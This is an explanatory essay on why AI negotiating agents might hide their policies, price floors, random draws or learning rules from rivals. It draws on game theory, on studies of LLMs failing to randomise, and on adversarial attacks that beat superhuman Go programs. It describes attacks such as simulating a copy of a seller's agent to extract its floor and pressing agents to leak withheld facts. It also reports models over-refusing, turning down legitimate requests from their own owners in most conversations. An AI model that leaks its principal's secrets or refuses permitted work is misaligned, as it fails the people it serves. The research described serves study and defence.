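# Strategic incentives for AI agents to stay opaque or unpredictable to rivals

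## What an AI agent can hide and how a rival can read it

An AI agent is a program that acts on somebody's behalf, and it may deal with another agent that has a different owner. Anyone who gets hold of the program can copy it, read it and rerun it on other inputs, which they can't do with a human negotiator. This can help the agent's owner, because a rival who has read the agent has grounds to trust it, but it can also hurt the owner, because the rival can see the agent's next move or the worst deal it would accept. Game theory provides most of the tools for telling these situations apart.

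*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car sale. The owner tells her agent, which runs on a large language model (LLM), to ask $15,000, accept no less than $12,000, and reveal neither that minimum nor her eagerness to sell. Suppose the buyer also sends an agent, with orders to pay at most $14,000, and can run a private copy of the seller's agent, including its briefing. He asks the copy for its lowest price, learns that it is $12,000, and offers that amount in the real negotiation. He gets the whole $2,000 of possible gain. If only the seller has a copy of the other side's agent, she learns the buyer's $14,000 limit and gets the gain instead.

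So both would hide their limits. The seller would also hide how many ultimatums her agent withstands before it gives in, and any odd phrase that makes it give in at once. But she would be glad to prove that her agent describes cars honestly, and the buyer would be glad to prove that his agent pays after the handover.

Economists call such a limit a reservation value, the worst price a bargainer would accept rather than walk away. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), LLM buyers and sellers each have one, and neither side can see the other's. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff in December 2025, agents running on Claude models represented both buyers and sellers and negotiated 186 real sales. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, the intake interview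 asked participants for their minimum acceptable prices, which would be useful information for a buyer's agent.

### Five things to hide

The price floor is only one kind of secret, and the reasons for keeping it don't carry over to the others.

The most short-lived secret is the *draw*, the action a randomising agent ends up taking on one occasion. If the seller's agent responds to each ultimatum by holding firm or giving way with equal probability, a buyer who knew the draw in advance could issue an ultimatum only when it would work. Once the agent has acted, the draw is public and the secret has no further value.

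The draw comes from the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses, including the odds it uses when it randomises. Examples are "hold firm half the time" and "cut the price by $500 whenever the buyer threatens to leave". A buyer who knows the second policy can threaten six times and bring the price of a car down from $15,000 to $12,000. A rival who has worked out a policy can keep using it in later deals until the owner changes it. How much the owner loses depends on how good the policy is, and with some policies the owner loses nothing when a rival knows them.

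The $12,000 floor is part of the agent's *type*, its private information about what it values, how strong it is and where its weak points are. The seller's keenness is also part of her type, and an agent can reveal it without giving a number, as in Li and Shi's example of an agent that remarks that she "seems pretty motivated". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes information as "a strategic asset", so a selfish party normally guards it. But an owner whose car is in excellent condition wants the buyer to know that, and he can't take her word for it.

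An agent also has a *learning rule*, by which it changes its policy with experience. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) formally separates the two. The policy maps what the agent has observed to an action, while the learning rule maps the policy's current parameters to new ones, typically by a small step in whatever direction raises expected reward. Two agents that behave identically today can therefore behave differently next month if their learning rules differ. For example, an agent might sell cars every week and lower its asking prices after each failed sale. A dealer who knew this could walk away from a few cars he didn't much want, then buy the one he did want at the lower price. Passing up those cars to change the agent's later policy would be pointless if the agent never learned.

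The last secret is the *weights or code*, the file the agent runs from. In a neural network, the weights are the numbers set by training, often many billions of them. A rival wants the file mainly as a way to the other secrets, since with it he can run the agent as often as he likes and search for inputs that break it. The file doesn't contain the seller's floor, which is in the briefing, or the result of the coin toss for the next ultimatum, which hasn't happened yet. But knowing the policy makes the type easier to guess, because the rival can brief his copy with a floor of $11,000, then $12,000, then $13,000, and check which version haggles most like the real agent has so far.

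### A few terms from game theory

Suppose the price is settled and each agent can still either cooperate or defect. The seller's agent defects by concealing a fault in the car, and the buyer's agent defects by stopping the payment after the handover. The first number in each cell is the seller's payoff, and the second is the buyer's.

| | Buyer's agent cooperates | Buyer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
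| **Seller's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Seller's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs that fit the version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), where a player who switches to defection gains 1 and makes the other lose 2.

A *best response* is the action or policy that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the buyer's agent cooperates, the seller's agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the buyer's agent defects, the seller's agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the seller's agent's best response either way, and the same is true for the buyer's agent. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The only one here is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1.

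Both agents would do better with 2 each. Moving to that outcome would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and a strict one because both gain. But neither agent can get there alone. A *maximin strategy* is the one with the best guaranteed payoff against any opponent. Cooperation guarantees 0 and defection guarantees 1, so defection is also the maximin strategy.

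In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other side's loss. The game in the table above is not zero-sum (its cells add up to 4, 3, 3 and 2), so it leaves room for a Pareto improvement. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum and leaves none. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to predict the other's move. It proves that only the predicting player benefits in zero-sum games, and finds that both players can gain when a lack of trust is the only obstacle to a deal.

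### Reading the odds and reading the draw

The value of a prediction depends on what the rival learns. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) distinguish two cases in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Bob sends a robot to play a game against Alice, and the robot may use a mixed strategy, which means it chooses among actions at random with fixed odds. Alice can analyse the robot first, but this lowers her payoff by a fixed amount, the simulation cost. She learns the odds under *mixed-strategy simulation* and which action the robot will draw under *pure-strategy simulation*.

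Suppose Alice and the robot play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and the robot plays each move one third of the time. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only those probabilities, which don't help her because every move she could play averages 0 points. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the robot's move before each round. If it is about to play rock, she plays paper, so she wins every round. Over a hundred rounds she earns 100 points, before subtracting the points she gives up to simulate.

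The gap arises because Alice has to pick one reply for all the possible draws when she knows only the odds, but can pick the best reply to each draw when she knows it. In any game, her average result over the draws is never lower when she can choose this way, so a rival never does worse by reading the draw if doing so takes no extra resources.

The timing of the randomisation also matters. Bob could instead own three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, and roll a die at home to choose which to send. Each move would still have a one-in-three chance, but each robot would be fully predictable. When Alice analyses the one he sent, either kind of simulation gives her its exact move. To hide the draw from a rival who can read only policies, the robot must randomise after the rival has read it.

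An LLM agent normally picks its words with some randomness, unless the operator switches that off. A buyer with a copy of the seller's agent could run it two hundred times and find that it concedes in about half the runs. He could then estimate the odds that it will concede in the real negotiation, but to predict whether it will, he would also need the random numbers it is going to use.

### Programs that read each other

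With so much to lose by being read, an owner needs a reason to allow it at all. The classic reason comes from Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, who looked at a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a computer program instead of a move. A program is a list of instructions, but it is also a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz has both players submit this one, where P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two programs:

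```
IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

Two copies find that their texts match, and both cooperate. The pair is an equilibrium because if a player submits anything else, the texts don't match, the other program defects, and the player gets at most 1 instead of 2. Tennenholtz calls a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a *program equilibrium*, but the program described here is older. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998.

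In this set-up, each player's move can depend on the other's *policy*, so a player can no longer defect unnoticed against a cooperator. The players are no kinder than before, and the game is still played only once. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since a program that always defects is a best response to another that always defects.

Tennenholtz's second theorem is more general. Each player has a minimum payoff that the others cannot push it below, which is 1 in the table above. A program equilibrium exists for every outcome that the players' strategies can produce and that gives each player at least this minimum. The programs contain the agreed strategies and a punishment for whoever submits a different text. Open code can therefore support uneven agreements as well as the fair outcome of 2 each. For example, the buyer's agent might always cooperate while the seller's agent cooperates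 only half the time, so that the seller averages 2.5 and the buyer exactly 1.

Comparing program texts is also a brittle way to recognise a cooperative partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that an extra comment in one of the two programs is enough to cause defection. Later designs instead search for a proof that the other program will cooperate. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) can cooperate with partners whose code differs from their own, but never with one that defects against them.

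Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a relative called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it defects if the search fails. Against its own copy this looks hopelessly circular, yet if the length limit is generous enough the two cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic: if a system can prove "should a proof of P exist, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". DupocBot does cooperate whenever it finds a proof of P, so the condition holds, and a proof is there to find. (The length limit makes the full argument more delicate.)

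In practice, proofs about an opponent's program have been very hard to obtain. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

### How far present agents can be read

Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that mutual transparency of this sort had "yet to find practical applications". Since then, several groups have made it work with LLMs, though in small games.

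One obstacle is that most agents are not readable programs. With closed weights, the developer keeps the file on its own servers, and outsiders can only send inputs and see the outputs. With open weights, anyone can download the file and run it themselves. But Lin and colleagues stress that even a rival who has the weights can't read a policy from them, because the numbers have no structure that another agent could interpret, and feeding one network's weights into another takes a prohibitive amount of computation. For now, open weights mostly let a rival query the agent without limits or monitoring, and tamper with it.

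Closed weights may also protect less than they seem to. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, as both sides did in Project Deal. A buyer whose agent uses the same model as the seller's already has something close to a copy of the seller's agent, without its instructions. Duclaux and colleagues model this partial knowledge as a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be running. Full transparency assigns all the probability to the true program, while with no transparency the distribution is the same whichever program the opponent runs. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. However, the players chose from a fixed list of programs known to both, and real companies could not count on having such a list.

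Source code is now much easier to read than weights. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had LLMs write programs that take the opponent's source code as input and respond to it. Lin and colleagues had an LLM rewrite one agent's code as a best response to another's, and reported success in several simple coordination games and a grid-world foraging task.

Glass writes his nine strategies as short documents in plain English instead of code. Claude Opus 4.6 reads two of them and decides whether the first would share a sum of money with the second or take it all. The strategy that always takes finished last, because eight of the nine, including itself, took everything when paired with it. A language model can handle paraphrase, which defeats Tennenholtz's program, but it occasionally misreads a document. In Glass's game the document is the policy, whereas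 a company that hands over a description of its agent could be describing a different agent.

Many LLMs also write out their reasoning before they answer. In the car sale, that text might well state the floor and the next offer, and a buyer who could see it would have little need to simulate anything. Usually, though, he sees only the messages addressed to him. The written reasoning may also leave out some of what produced the answer, so an owner who published it would still not reveal the whole policy.

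The easiest way for a rival to learn what an agent is hiding is to ask. Li and Shi tested 13 models in conversations where a counterparty pressed the agent for information its owner wanted kept private. Nine of the models mostly refused and still did what their owners asked, but those nine leaked a withheld fact in 12% of conversations on the original test items and in 18% on items written later. In two of the three conditions, the agents had explicit instructions to stay loyal. The tests also cover failures other than leaks, so these figures don't measure how often a buyer who pressed directly for a seller's lowest price would learn it. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are not the newest.

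Other models leaked in only 3% and 1% of conversations, by refusing nearly everything. They turned down legitimate requests in 67% and 82% of conversations, including some from their owners.

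## Why a randomising agent must hide its next move but not its odds

Suppose a defender has one guard and two buildings, a warehouse worth 3 and an office worth 1. Each night she sends the guard to one building, and an attacker raids one without seeing where the guard went. He gets nothing if the building is guarded. Otherwise he takes its value and the defender loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives her loss.

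| | Attacker raids the warehouse | Attacker raids the office |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at the warehouse** | 0 | 1 |
| **Guard at the office** | 3 | 0 |

A defender who always guards the warehouse loses 1 a night once the attacker notices and raids the office instead. If she always guarded the office, she would lose 3. She can do better by randomising. If she guards the warehouse with probability p, she loses 3(1 − p) on average when he raids the warehouse and p when he raids the office. He will choose the target with the larger average loss, so she wants to make that loss as small as possible. As p rises, the first loss falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That gives 3(1 − p) = p, or p = 3/4, and her expected loss is then 0.75 wherever he goes.

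The attacker can do a similar calculation. If he raids the warehouse one night in four and the office on the other nights, he gains 0.75 a night on average wherever the guard is. He mostly raids the office, the less valuable building, because the guard is mostly at the warehouse.

So she can hold him to 0.75, and he can make sure of 0.75. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two figures always coincide in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, provided that both sides may randomise. Write u(x, y) for one player's expected payoff when that player uses the mix x and the opponent uses the mix y. The minimax theorem is then:

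max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

The left side is what the player can guarantee against an opponent who knows x and picks the most damaging y. The right side is what the player gets if the opponent must choose a mix first and the player replies to it. Since the two are equal, seeing the other's mix in advance gives neither an advantage, as long as that mix is optimal.

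The defender could therefore post her odds on the warehouse gate. An attacker who read that the guard is there three nights in four, chosen at random, would still gain only 0.75 a night.

Hiding the odds helps only a defender who has got them wrong. Suppose she guards the warehouse with probability 0.6. An attacker who knows this raids it every night and takes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average, which is 0.45 more than the 0.75 she would lose under her maximin policy. That difference is the *exploitability* of her policy, or how much she loses, relative to her maximin payoff, to a rival who knows the policy and plays a best response. Strong game-playing programs have lost to opponents who found such faults. An attacker who doesn't know her odds and sticks to his own optimal mix still gains only 0.75. She loses less in this game if she guards the warehouse too often. With probability 0.9, she loses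 0.9 to an attacker who knows her odds.

### What a leaked draw costs

If the attacker learns each evening where the guard is going, he raids the office on three nights in four and the warehouse on the other. The defender then loses 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 a night on average, twice as much as before, although her odds are still optimal.

Suppose the draw leaks only when a dispatcher in the attacker's pay is on duty, which happens on any given night with probability q. Her optimal mix then loses 1.5 on those nights and 0.75 on the others, or 0.75 + 0.75q on average. Always guarding the warehouse loses 1 whether or not the dispatcher is on duty, because there is no draw to leak. The two policies lose the same amount on average at q = 1/3. If the draw leaks more often than that, she should guard the warehouse every night. Whatever the value of q, no mix between these two policies beats the better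 one.

The attacker may also have to pay for what he learns. The 2023 result by Kovařík and colleagues, that only the predicting player can benefit in a zero-sum game, holds whatever the price. If he can expect v without simulation, then he gets at least v and she gets at most −v in every equilibrium. He can always ignore the option and play his maximin mix, and he can't gain anything that she doesn't lose. Their example is a game in which one player picks a number, the other tries to guess it, and the loser pays the winner 1. With ten numbers, the guesser loses 0.8 a round on average. If he can read the number for free, he wins 1 every round. (In games that are not zero-sum, reading the draw can hurt both sides, as in another of their examples, about a guessed password.)

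In the two-building game, when the defender plays her optimal mix, seeing her draw before choosing a target is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 to the attacker. He never buys this information at a higher price. At any price c between zero and 0.75, the game has a single equilibrium, in which he buys the information one night in three and otherwise raids the office, while she guards the warehouse with probability 1 − c/3. At a price of 0.3, she guards it nine nights in ten.

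In this equilibrium, her expected loss is 1 whether the look costs 0.7 or 0.01, which is exactly what she would lose if she stopped randomising. This fits a general result by Kovařík and colleagues that changing the simulation cost does not change the simulated player's payoff as long as the cost stays between certain thresholds. An owner who makes her agent's draws somewhat harder to read may therefore gain nothing unless the cost to the rival passes such a threshold.

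### What an agent needs in order to randomise

An agent needs random numbers that its rival can't obtain. Most software computes random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same series. A rival who has the agent's code and its seed can compute every draw in advance.

An attacker may not have to steal the seed. Suppose the defender's program takes its seed from the clock, in whole seconds, when it starts. An attacker who has the code and knows the hour in which the program started has only 3,600 seeds to try. He can run the code with each seed and compare the resulting schedule with where the guard has been. After a month of observed nights, almost certainly only the right seed still fits, and from then on he knows every draw. An agent can avoid this problem by taking its numbers from an operating system generator that collects unpredictable physical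 noise. It should also draw as late as possible, because a guard roster printed a month ahead contains thirty draws that somebody could leak.

The agent's next move must also be unpredictable from its past moves. If a guard repeats a cycle of three nights at the warehouse and one at the office, his frequencies are right, but an attacker who spots the cycle takes 1.5 a night, as much as he would with a spy in the dispatch room. A rival can look for such patterns with simple statistics. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), a study of six LLMs in 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, sorts each move by whether it repeats the player's previous one, beats it or loses to it. If an agent randomises properly, its previous move doesn't affect these proportions.

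Systems of this kind existed long before LLM agents. From 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to randomise their checkpoints and dog patrols, so that someone who had watched for weeks still couldn't tell where the next patrol would be.

Poker programs applied the idea to far larger games. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), they are based on counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from 2007. The program plays against itself many times. After each hand, it calculates how much better every other action would have done and shifts its odds towards the better ones. In two-player zero-sum games, its average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium. Libratus, which relied on this method, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. A program that reached the equilibrium exactly could publish its betting odds for every possible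 hand and still break even in the long run, as long as it hid its cards and its random draws.

### Language models are poor at randomising

LLMs don't play poker this way. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports "knowing-doing gaps" in their play, and *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that a model can discuss a hand fluently and correctly but still miss the frequencies that equilibrium requires. The same problem appears in much simpler tasks.

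Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each probability. All eight models nearly always answered 0 when the stated probability was below one half and 1 when it was above. When the requested probability was 45%, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 in 2% of the calls.

Newer models do no better. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them on nine target probabilities between 1% and 99%. When the odds were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier action every time. If a defender told such a model to guard the warehouse with probability 3/4, it would guard the warehouse every night, and she would lose 1 instead of 0.75. Reasoning before the answer didn't help, and it made Qwen3.8 much worse.

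An LLM picks each word by a random draw, but it can still fail to randomise its choices. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model, put nearly all the probability on one answer before the draw. In some of their tests, the top answer was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that evens out the probabilities, can't fix a gap that large. A 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the maximum was 2. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

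The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant seems to cause much of the mismatch between the odds a model is asked to follow and the odds it produces. Jang and colleagues measured this mismatch in the OLMo-2 models after each stage of training, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The mismatch grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the raw model to 0.44 at the end.

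West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested Llama 3.1 models at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see the probability a model gave to each move, but not the move it would draw. The opponent always played the best counter to the most likely move. A player that gave each move an equal chance would break even on average. Over 500 games of ten rounds, the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's assistant version won 17% and lost 67%. The assistant versions tested were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

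### Even odds can hide a pattern

A model that sees its own earlier moves often achieves the right frequencies by following a pattern that makes its next move predictable. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had older Llama and Qwen models play 50 rounds of matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match, the other if they don't. The prompt stated that the equilibrium is 50/50. When answering without reasoning, the three larger models came very close to those frequencies, but by switching back and forth between heads and tails. In some runs, one player won every round even though both players showed heads exactly half the time.

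Foster found the same habit in newer models. When asked to make ten choices in a row at even odds, with their previous choices visible, five of the six models switched from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each action, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48. With odds of one in three, Gemma 4 chose the rarer action exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. If the defender's agent filled quotas like this, an attacker who had seen the guard at the warehouse several nights running would know that the guard was due to be at the office soon.

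### Choosing the odds is a separate skill

Somebody else supplies the odds in these coin-flip tasks, but in a game the agent has to find them itself. They depend on the opponent's payoffs, which are easy to overlook. The defender's 3/4 is the probability that leaves the attacker equally well off attacking either building.

Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies in which one player, Row, wins by matching. He raised Row's prize for matching on one of the two actions, Top, from two to eight times a base amount, and left the opponent's prizes unchanged. Row should still play Top half the time, because any other odds would give the opponent something to exploit. But with the larger prize, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies when they reasoned first. In the 2001 experiment from which Foster took the game, human players chose it 96% of the time.

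The models often worked out the correct equilibrium odds and then argued for a single action. Foster read a sample of their written reasoning and found this in all 16 Gemma 4 replies and all 12 Qwen3.8 replies. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one".

When both prizes for matching were the same, the models had no reason to prefer either action, and they nearly always took the one that the prompt listed first. The three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360 replies, so a rival who knew the order in the prompt could have predicted nearly every move. These models chose each action about half the time overall only because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts.

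### Giving the draw to something else

A simple remedy is to let ordinary software make the draw. Foster repeated both experiments with a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and let each model decide whether to use it. The error columns give the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and how often the model chose the action. The last two columns are about the game.

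| Model | Error without tool | Error with tool | Used the tool in the game with unequal prizes | Could a rival still profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly always | not detectably |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | not detectably |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (at the highest prize) | yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | yes |
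| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | yes |

With the tool, all six models follow stated odds about as closely as this number of trials can measure. In the two-building game, the defender would lose at most 0.09 a night from an error of three points. But in matching pennies, where the models had to choose their own odds, four of the six remained exploitable. Foster used half of each model's answers to pick the rival's best reply and tested it on the other half, where it earned about 4% to 14% more than the rival's equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4 mostly did not use the tool once the prizes differed. Nemotron used it almost every time, but with the wrong odds when it played the opponent's role.

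Others have also found that supplying random numbers is not enough. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had five models race seven horses against each other, each horse running once, in a game where picking at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before every round the program privately suggested a random horse. The weaker models ignored the suggestions even when the prompt explained that following them was the equilibrium strategy. The stronger ones followed them more after this hint, but went back to deliberate choices against weak opponents, whose habits they could exploit. (A human who tried the game lost repeatedly with clever plans, then began to randomise with the help of prime numbers and broke even.)

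Where the owner can work out the right odds, Foster suggests prescribing them and supplying the tool. If the model has to work out the odds itself, it could state them and leave the draw to a program. Jang and colleagues give some reason to think this would work, at least when the prompt already contains the odds. GPT-4o missed the target distribution by 0.52 on average when it had to produce one answer per call, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before, but by only 0.03 when it described the whole distribution. If the stated odds were optimal, a rival could read them without doing harm, and only the program's random number would have to stay private.

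A model can also make its own randomness, with more effort. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then compute their choice from it, for example by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by the number of options. Each character may be somewhat biased, but the biases largely cancel out over a long string. They had DeepSeek-R1 play 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. It scored close to zero on average with this method, and worse when they just told it to play randomly.

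Jang and colleagues are more pessimistic, since step-by-step sampling instructions barely helped GPT-4o in their tests. Misaki and Akiba got much better results from the same model, probably because Jang's procedure required GPT-4o to come up with a single random number, and its single numbers are badly biased.

A string can pass a statistical test without being secret. A rival who can see the model's written reasoning can read the string and compute the move. Misaki and Akiba also found that long reasoning produces complicated strings even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word. Such a string may look random, but a rival with a copy of the model and the same prompt could generate the same string and work out the move.

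## What a rival gains from knowing a flawed policy or a learning rule

The defender with one guard can publish her odds because they are optimal, and she can calculate them by hand because her game has only two buildings. Go and no-limit poker are far too large for that, so programs play approximations, and nobody knows exactly how exploitable these are. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that even a strategy not designed to exploit anyone may be exploitable, because computing a safe one takes too much work.

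An agent may also leave its maximin policy on purpose. Suppose the attacker raids the warehouse on half the nights instead of a quarter of them. If the defender sticks to her optimal odds, she still loses 0.75 a night, and he does no worse for his mistake. If she always guards the warehouse, her loss falls to 0.5 a night, because he succeeds only when he raids the office. But an attacker who knows she is doing this will raid the office every night and take 1. If she compromises by guarding the warehouse with probability 0.9, she loses 0.6 a night to the careless attacker and 0.9 to the informed one. In this game, her exploitability rises by as much as she gains from the attacker's mistake.

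So she now has a reason to hide her odds. An attacker could also set a trap by raiding the warehouse often for a few weeks to draw the guard there, then switching to the office.

In *Safe opponent exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) worked out when an agent can profit from a weak opponent without taking this risk. The opponent has to make mistakes, which they call gifts, that lower his payoff even against the equilibrium policy. The two-building game has no gifts, but it would allow them if there were also an unguarded shed worth 0.25. An attacker who raided the shed would take 0.25 instead of the 0.75 he could have expected that night, which would put the defender 0.5 ahead. She could then safely guard the warehouse for certain on two nights, because she would lose at most 0.25 a night more than with her optimal odds. If she never risks more than she has gained from his gifts, her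 average loss stays at or below 0.75 even against an attacker who knows her whole plan.

But she must know the equilibrium to count the gifts. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that safe exploitation has worked in small games, where players typically know the equilibrium in advance. In no-limit hold'em, successful programs compute an equilibrium only for a simplified version of the game.

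### How attackers beat superhuman Go programs

The best evidence of how much a flawed policy can hurt an agent comes from Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see which moves it favoured, but they didn't use its weights. They trained an attacker in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

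At 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how far the program searches before it plays), KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97% of games against it. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Yet the attacker is so weak at Go that human amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

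This was the second flaw Wang and colleagues found. An earlier attacker tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After they added a rule against early passing, that attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found the ring.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original ring attacker soon won almost no games. After more training against the new version, its win rate was back up to 47% at 4,096 visits.

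Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own extra training on ring positions, as of May 2024. The second trained an attacker and a defender against each other over nine rounds. The third was a professional-level Go program built on a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old type. At 65,536 visits per move, newly trained attackers beat the three versions in 56%, 42% and 78% of games, respectively.

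Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring. A person who has seen one can easily handle the others, but the networks had to learn each variant more or less separately. The nine-round defender became harder to beat when it searched more. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits but 4% when it used 4,096.

These networks date from 2023 and 2024, so the win rates may not hold for newer versions of KataGo. The results still show that a large flaw can remain in a superhuman program after several serious attempts to remove it.

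### What access to the victim is worth

Wang and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled test of simulation, in which the passing attacker played KataGo at 8 visits per move. The attacker won 15% of games when it predicted replies from KataGo's network alone, and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. Simulating the search multiplied the attacker's computation by the amount of search that KataGo did. Exact simulation didn't help the final ring attacker against KataGo at up to 128 visits, probably because a ring doesn't depend on predicting every reply correctly.

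The researchers also tried the ring attacker on two strong Go programs it had never trained against, and it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the trick by studying the attacker's game records. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero. Access to the victim was important for finding the flaw, but an expert could then exploit it just by studying the records.

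*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) compared attackers that see inside the target with attackers that see only the game. Those with inside access did better both early in training and at the end. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), such an attacker receives the target's chosen action along with its value estimates and internal activations. Part of the advantage could therefore come from knowing which action the target drew from its policy, which would help even against a perfect policy.

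Attackers can also do well without access to a victim's internal workings. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), attackers reliably beat their victims in simulated physical contests after training for less than 3% as many steps as the victims had. But the victims' policies were fixed, and the attackers could practise against them without limit. A rival who meets an agent only in real deals has far fewer chances to experiment.

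### Extorting an agent that adapts

A rival can exploit an agent's learning rule as well as a fixed policy. If the rival knows how the agent learns, it can choose the experiences the agent learns from.

Suppose the two agents from the car sale play their Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. In that game, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2, on top of the 1 that each gets when both defect. The seller's agent cooperates with probability 0.6 after a round in which the buyer's agent cooperated, and never after a round in which it defected. If the buyer's agent cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the seller's agent cooperates in a share 0.6y. Their average payoffs are:

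seller: 1 + 2y − 0.6y = 1 + 1.4y

buyer: 1 − y + 1.2y = 1 + 0.2y

The buyer's agent does best by always cooperating, which gives the buyer 1.2 and the seller 2.4. If both always cooperated, each would get 2. Whatever the buyer's agent does, the seller's gain over mutual defection is seven times the buyer's.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player can impose such a relation in any repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with a strategy that remembers only the previous round:

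(own score − P) = χ × (rival's score − P)

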